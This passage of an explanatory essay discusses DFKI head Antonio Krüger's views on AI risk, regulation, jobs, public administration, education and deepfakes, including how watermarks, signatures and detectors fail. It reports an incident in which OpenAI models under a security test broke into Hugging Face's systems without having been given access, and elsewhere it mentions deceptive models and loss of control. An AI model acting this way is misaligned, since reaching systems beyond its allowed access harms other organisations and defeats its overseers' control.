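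Whether open source helps depends largely on the danger. Openness is mostly an advantage against faulty systems, the danger Krüger puts first, but mostly a disadvantage against deliberate misuse by criminals. It could help or hurt with loss of control, because outsiders may spot a deceptive model sooner but nobody can switch off every copy. One compromise is to let independent testers examine a model thoroughly before anyone publishes its parameters. Amodei's proposal would give outsiders access without publishing the parameters, though much would depend on who chooses the outsiders.

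### Regulation and the missing airbag

Krüger has never opposed regulation in principle. In August 2022, as head of DFKI, he told Table.Media that the AI Act could make Europe a global pioneer, and explained where he thought it could still be improved. At the time, he feared a law that would stifle innovation. In 2025 he called for investment in safety technology and warned against relying on regulation alone.

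When the 2026 International AI Safety Report came out, Krüger said in DFKI's announcement, "What we don't have yet is an airbag for AI," meaning a reliable mechanism that protects people before major damage occurs. The law can't require companies to install such a mechanism until it exists. According to DFKI's summary, the report recommends layers of protection that make up for one another's weaknesses. The number of companies publishing voluntary safety plans had doubled in a year, but the technical precautions remained vulnerable.

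The history of the real airbag does not fully support the idea that technology should lead and rules follow. Engineers had working airbags in the 1970s, but American carmakers resisted a requirement to fit them for years. Airbags became standard in every new car in the United States, including cheap ones, only after Congress made them compulsory in the 1990s. The comparison is also weaker for extinction, because engineers improved airbags by crashing thousands of cars and studying the wrecks, while a protection against losing control of AI for good would have to work the first time.

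Krüger also wants a German AI safety institute, and said that other major AI nations are a step ahead. He describes an institute that would monitor risks and advise the government, but does not mention a power to block models. It might be hard to staff. Hagendorff says that Germany has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense and trains almost nobody who could test models independently. He would benefit from such posts himself, but his claim about professorships is easy to check.

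In 2022 and 2023, Krüger warned mainly about too much regulation. By early 2026 he wanted the state to prepare more urgently. He was calling for a permanent public body and admitted that no reliable protection against major damage exists. This brings him somewhat closer to the people who signed the appeals, but nothing in these remarks suggests that he now expects extinction. A safety institute of this kind would be just as useful against faulty medical software.

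### The break-in of July 2026

Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reported that OpenAI models undergoing a security test in July 2026 broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Only months earlier, DFKI had summarised the safety report as finding that AI-assisted cyberattacks were not yet fully autonomous.

A spokesman for Germany's digital ministry spoke of a "paradigm shift" after the incident, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Hackerangriff von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026). Saarland Informatics Campus' *Saarbrücker Experte besorgt über autonomen Hackerangriff von OpenAI-KI* (2026), a short notice, reports concern at DFKI's Saarbrücken site and the view there that the incident must be a wake-up call for politicians and society. The notice credits an unnamed Saarbrücken expert. Krüger works in Saarbrücken, but so do many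 other DFKI researchers, so the words can't be attributed to him.

Others suspected that the alarm was for show. Bergt (2026), in *KI startet Cyberangriff*, a commentary in the left-leaning newspaper taz, argued that the excitement suited the big technology companies because it advertised their power. The broadcaster n-tv asked whether it was a dam bursting or a publicity stunt, above the report by Kipper (2026), in *Aufsehenerregend*. A pure stunt is hard to believe, since Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed the attack the week before, though a company can still benefit from alarm over a real event.

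Hagendorff called the break-in an example of the gradual loss of control, not an outlier. It did not come close to causing human extinction, and people at Hugging Face detected and contained it. But it is awkward for Krüger's position, because nobody had given the models access to Hugging Face, so EFF's advice simply not to give AI control over dangerous things would not have prevented it.

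## What he says about work, education and deepfakes

Krüger is more optimistic about AI in everyday life than his warnings suggest. In an interview with Diplomatisches Magazin, given while the European Parliament was still debating the AI Act, he said an AI companion should give people recommendations that suit their goals, in their own language and with regard for their culture. The machine would contribute speed, memory, factual knowledge and freedom from fatigue, while the human would still do the reasoning, choose the right action and make the final decision. He mentioned the emergency room, shopping, climbing, and robots that work alongside people in care and in factories.

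He did not spell these examples out, but in an emergency room, a 58-year-old man who speaks only Turkish might arrive with stomach pain. The companion would translate what he says, find diabetes in his records and point out that a heart attack can feel like stomach trouble, especially in diabetics. It would recommend starting with an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The doctor would see that the man is pale and sweating, and order the ECG.

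If an AI companion saves each of the three doctors on a night shift a third of their time, the hospital can keep all three, and patients will wait less. Or it can schedule only two, in which case AI has replaced one doctor while still assisting the others. Krüger's idea of a companion describes how a person and a machine share a task, but the hospital's managers decide how many people keep that task.

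Parts of the interview are out of date. Krüger compared AI to pliers, which amplify force, and to a car, which amplifies mobility, and he said that an AI system pursues no goals and has no will. Whether or not AI has a will, agents now pursue the goals people give them over many steps. Models can also work through very long arguments. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The doctor should therefore keep the final decision because she can examine the patient and has to answer for a mistake, not merely because the machine can't reason. Krüger's statement that "humans set the purposes" is less dated, since it is a demand about how people should use AI and doesn't depend on what AI can do.

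Krüger has since gone beyond the pliers comparison. In *AI as a Transformer*, a DFKI magazine issue from November 2025, he called AI "more than a tool" and compared it to the wheel, the steam engine and electricity. The steam engine may be a less comforting comparison than he intended, because steam-powered looms made cloth cheap but also ruined many handloom weavers. He named healthcare, manufacturing and administration as sectors that stand to gain, and did not mention job losses.

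### Value creation is not the same as jobs

When BR24 asked him in 2025 whether AI was killing our future, Krüger said no and pointed to its great potential for creating value, "also for us here in Europe", according to Saarland University (2025). On Telekom's podcast, he said Germany in particular might benefit because its factories have vast amounts of industrial data, which companies could use for AI applications as computing capacity grows, DFKI reported. In his editorial in the November magazine, he also cited the federal government's aim for AI to account for ten percent of Germany's economic output by 2030.

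All of this concerns output. The value a company creates is roughly its sales minus what it buys from other companies. A translation agency with ten translators might sell €1,000,000 of work a year and spend €200,000 on rent, software and so on, creating €800,000 of value. If it then bought an AI system, took on more work and let four translators go, its sales might rise to €1,100,000 and its purchases to €250,000. It would then create €850,000 of value, so Krüger's prediction would have come true for this agency even though four people had lost their jobs. If the extra purchases came from an American AI provider, part of the gain would also show up in the United States. That worry fits the headline of his May 2025 newspaper interview, Saarland University's *Eine europäische KI macht uns technologisch souverän* (2025).

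Cornelius Schubert, a sociologist in Dortmund, offers some support for Krüger's optimism. In TU Dortmund's *What jobs can be replaced by AI?*, he expects that in most cases people and machines will divide the work differently and that AI will not take over a job completely. Jobs with many routine tasks are the easiest to replace. But employers can need fewer people even if no job disappears entirely. If AI speeds up a share s of the working time by a factor of k, and demand for the work grows by a factor of D, then

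jobs afterwards / jobs before = D × (1 − s + s/k)

If AI doubles the speed of 40% of the work in an office of 100 people, 80 people can do what 100 did. All 100 keep their jobs only if demand grows by a quarter. That might happen in software, where customers usually want more once it gets cheaper. It is unlikely in tax accounting, because people don't file more tax returns when the price falls.

Monika Schnitzer, an economist who advises the government, sees an advantage in the lower number. osna.fm's *AI & Jobs* quotes her as saying that AI could maintain or raise productivity with a smaller workforce, and that greater output would allow higher wages. She does not expect widespread displacement. IBE Ludwigshafen's *Beschäftigungseffekte der Digitalisierung und KI* (2025) points out that Germany's workforce will shrink anyway, because the baby boomers are retiring and the generations after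 them are smaller. If 20 of the 100 office workers retire and the employer does not replace them, nobody loses a job. This is probably the best argument for Krüger's optimism. It is weaker if the retirements leave gaps in nursing while AI saves labour in offices.

Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister, wrote in a Sunday newspaper that AI would noticeably change the labour market within the year, according to osna.fm's *German Digital Minister Warns AI Will Rapidly Reshape Germany's Job Market*. He expects software to generate most program code, agents to take over customer service and algorithms to handle routine legal tasks. But he called the change an accelerated shift, not "a hard break", and he wants Germany to use AI for growth, so he and Krüger disagree mostly about how much disruption to expect along the way.

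### The jobs in which people learn to decide

University graduates may feel the change first. The researcher and consultant Hans Rusinek told Handelsblatt (2026) that Germany was showing the first signs of a "graduation gap", a shortage of entry-level jobs for graduates, and that AI was probably a major cause. Junior staff often do preparatory work, which AI can take over more easily than a trade or nursing. Rusinek said that saving on junior staff is rational in the short term, but that a company that stops hiring them will eventually run out of experts and managers.

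The shortage builds up slowly. A firm with 40 experts who each stay for 20 years has to replace two a year. If it trains nobody for five years, it will be ten experts short, a quarter of its total. Because training takes years, the shortage appears long after the firm has made its savings.

This is a problem for the AI companion, because Krüger leaves the final decision to a human, who must be able to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Lawyers and engineers acquire much of that judgement by doing junior work, so a company that gives all its junior work to AI will later have fewer people who can supervise the AI. Krüger could answer that companies should redesign junior jobs so that beginners check the AI's work. That might well help, though checking a contract is different from drafting one.

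To find out how much of a graduation gap is due to AI, researchers could compare job advertisements for beginners in occupations that AI affects strongly with those in occupations it hardly affects, before and after late 2022. If advertisements fell by 30% in the first group and by 10% in the second, a weak economy might explain the 10% that both groups share, which would leave 20 percentage points. But software companies may also have hired too many people during the pandemic, so the researchers should check whether advertisements for experienced programmers fell just as much. If they did, AI's effect on beginners' tasks would be a poor explanation. Schnitzer, Wildberger and Rusinek give informed opinions without such a comparison, and Krüger's remarks on value creation don't contain one either.

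### Faster public offices

Krüger also wants Germany to expand its AI projects faster, and he considers AI especially effective in the administration of Saarland, according to an undated notice from Saarland University. A housing benefit office could use AI to spot missing documents, work out the applicant's income and draft a letter, which an official would then check and sign.

The companion's division of labour suits this work, and German law partly requires it. Federal law lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the case leaves no room for discretion.

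Faster decisions hardly increase demand, because they do not make more people eligible for housing benefit. In the formula above, D stays close to 1, so the office will need fewer hours of work. It can use the hours saved to clear a backlog or to avoid replacing officials who retire. Both would be welcome, provided the officials actually check the drafts. If an office sends 50,000 letters a year and 2% contain an error that nobody catches, 1,000 households get a wrong decision, and those who most need the money may be the least able to appeal.

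### What people still have to learn

Krüger has said little in public about ChatGPT in schools and universities, and his DFKI page does not list education among his media topics. When Saarland University was working out how to handle ChatGPT in early 2023, Saarland Informatics Campus' *Wie die Universität des Saarlandes mit der neuen Software ChatGPT umgehen will* (2023) mentioned the DFKI researcher Kevin Baum, not Krüger.

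In his 2022 article on everyday AI, Krüger wrote that users need to judge whether a tool suits their purpose, which is the closest he comes to a view on what people must learn. His example of climbing also applies to education. A companion can suggest the next hold, but a machine that carried the climber to the top would defeat the purpose. Similarly, a pupil who has a chatbot write her essay misses the practice that the teacher set it for.

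A study of AI and learning has to test pupils without the chatbot, because the chatbot alone could account for better homework. Hein, Högemann and colleagues, some of them at DFKI, studied which of a teacher's everyday tasks ChatGPT can help with. Their study is qualitative and does not measure what pupils learn. The doctors who became worse at detecting tumours after working with AI suggest that help can weaken a skill, but they had already learned that skill, while pupils are still learning theirs.

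### Deepfakes and the people who never used the tool

A deepfake is an image, sound or video made or altered with AI that falsely shows a person or event as real. Krüger discussed image generators in an interview with ComputerBase, but the announcement by Saarland Informatics Campus gives only the interview's theme. Deepfakes are not on his list of media topics.

Deepfakes fit badly into Krüger's usual approach, which starts from the user. Someone who generates a video of a mayor taking a bribe can easily judge whether it suits her purpose, but the video harms the mayor and the voters, who never used the tool. Unlike the danger Krüger ranks first, this harm doesn't depend on a fault in the tool, and a better tool can make the video more damaging.

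*Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (2026), a study by the Bundestag's office for technology assessment, says that forgers can make good deepfakes with less and less effort, and that viewers can no longer simply assume that even a live video is real. It also says that nobody has exact figures on how widely people use deepfake technology. *Multimodale Deepfake-Erkennung in der Praxis* (Jarvers, Bezzaoui and Fegert, 2026) points out that even trained people can hardly tell a good deepfake from a genuine recording.

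The simplest countermeasure is a label. *Leitfaden zu den KI-Kennzeichnungspflichten der EU* (Schwelle and Urban, 2026) explains that EU law has required a visible label on deepfakes since 2 August 2026, and that providers of AI systems must also mark their output in a machine-readable form. Honest advertisers and film-makers will probably comply, but fraudsters won't, and viewers who get used to labels may trust unlabelled fakes more. A label also does little for a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video, because the video humiliates her even if nobody believes it is real. The Bundestag study, last updated in August 2025, found gaps in German law for these cases when the victims are adults.

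### How watermarks, signatures and detectors fail

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the file itself. In one simple method, a secret key selects 10,000 pairs of pixels. The program makes one pixel in each pair brighter by one level, on a scale of 256, and the other darker by one level, which nobody can see. To look for the mark, a detector subtracts the second pixel from the first in every pair and takes the average. In an unmarked picture the average should be close to 0, and in a marked one close to 2. If the differences between the pixels have a standard deviation of 50, the average has a standard error of

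50 / √10,000 = 0.5

so a result of 2 is four standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce that about once in 30,000 unmarked pictures.

If someone crops the picture slightly, however, the detector compares the wrong pixels and the average drops back towards 0. Better watermarks survive cropping, but a forger can still try to remove them by running the picture through another image generator. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can also switch off the code that adds the watermark.

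A cryptographic signature works the other way round, by marking genuine material. The camera computes a short code from the picture and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, which no longer matches if even one pixel changes. C2PA, a consortium covered in iRights.Lab's *prompt Ausgabe Februar 2026* (2026), develops a standard for such records of origin. But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, so the copy looks like the millions of genuine pictures that never had one. A forger can also photograph a deepfake on a good screen, and the camera will sign that photo like any other. The same newsletter quotes a demand for a uniform AI label that nobody can remove and that stays attached when people share the content. The demand is reasonable, but the screenshot problem shows how hard it would be to meet.

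Detectors look for traces of forgery without help from the maker. Developers train them on real and fake examples, but according to the Bundestag study, many work only on particular kinds of deepfake. Forgers can also test a video against a detector and change it until it passes.

A detector's alarms are also less reliable when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform scans 100,000 videos, of which 100 are deepfakes, with a detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real videos. It flags 95 deepfakes and 1,998 real videos, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is correct. If a newsroom uses the same detector only on suspicious videos, half of which are fake, about 98% of the alarms are correct. Detectors are therefore more useful to journalists checking suspicious videos than to platforms filtering every upload. Krüger's colleagues in Berlin are working on detection in the News-Polygraph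 project, which is meant to reach people with warnings and corrections, according to DFKI's *Targeting deepfakes*.

Deepfakes also help people who want to deny something real. A politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. DFKI's *Trust in times of synthetic reality* describes it as a threat to the basis of democratic debate. If a detector finds no trace of forgery, the politician can still say that the forgery was too good to detect. A digital signature from the camera would be much stronger evidence, but recordings that embarrass politicians often come from bystanders' phones, and older phones are unlikely to have signed them.
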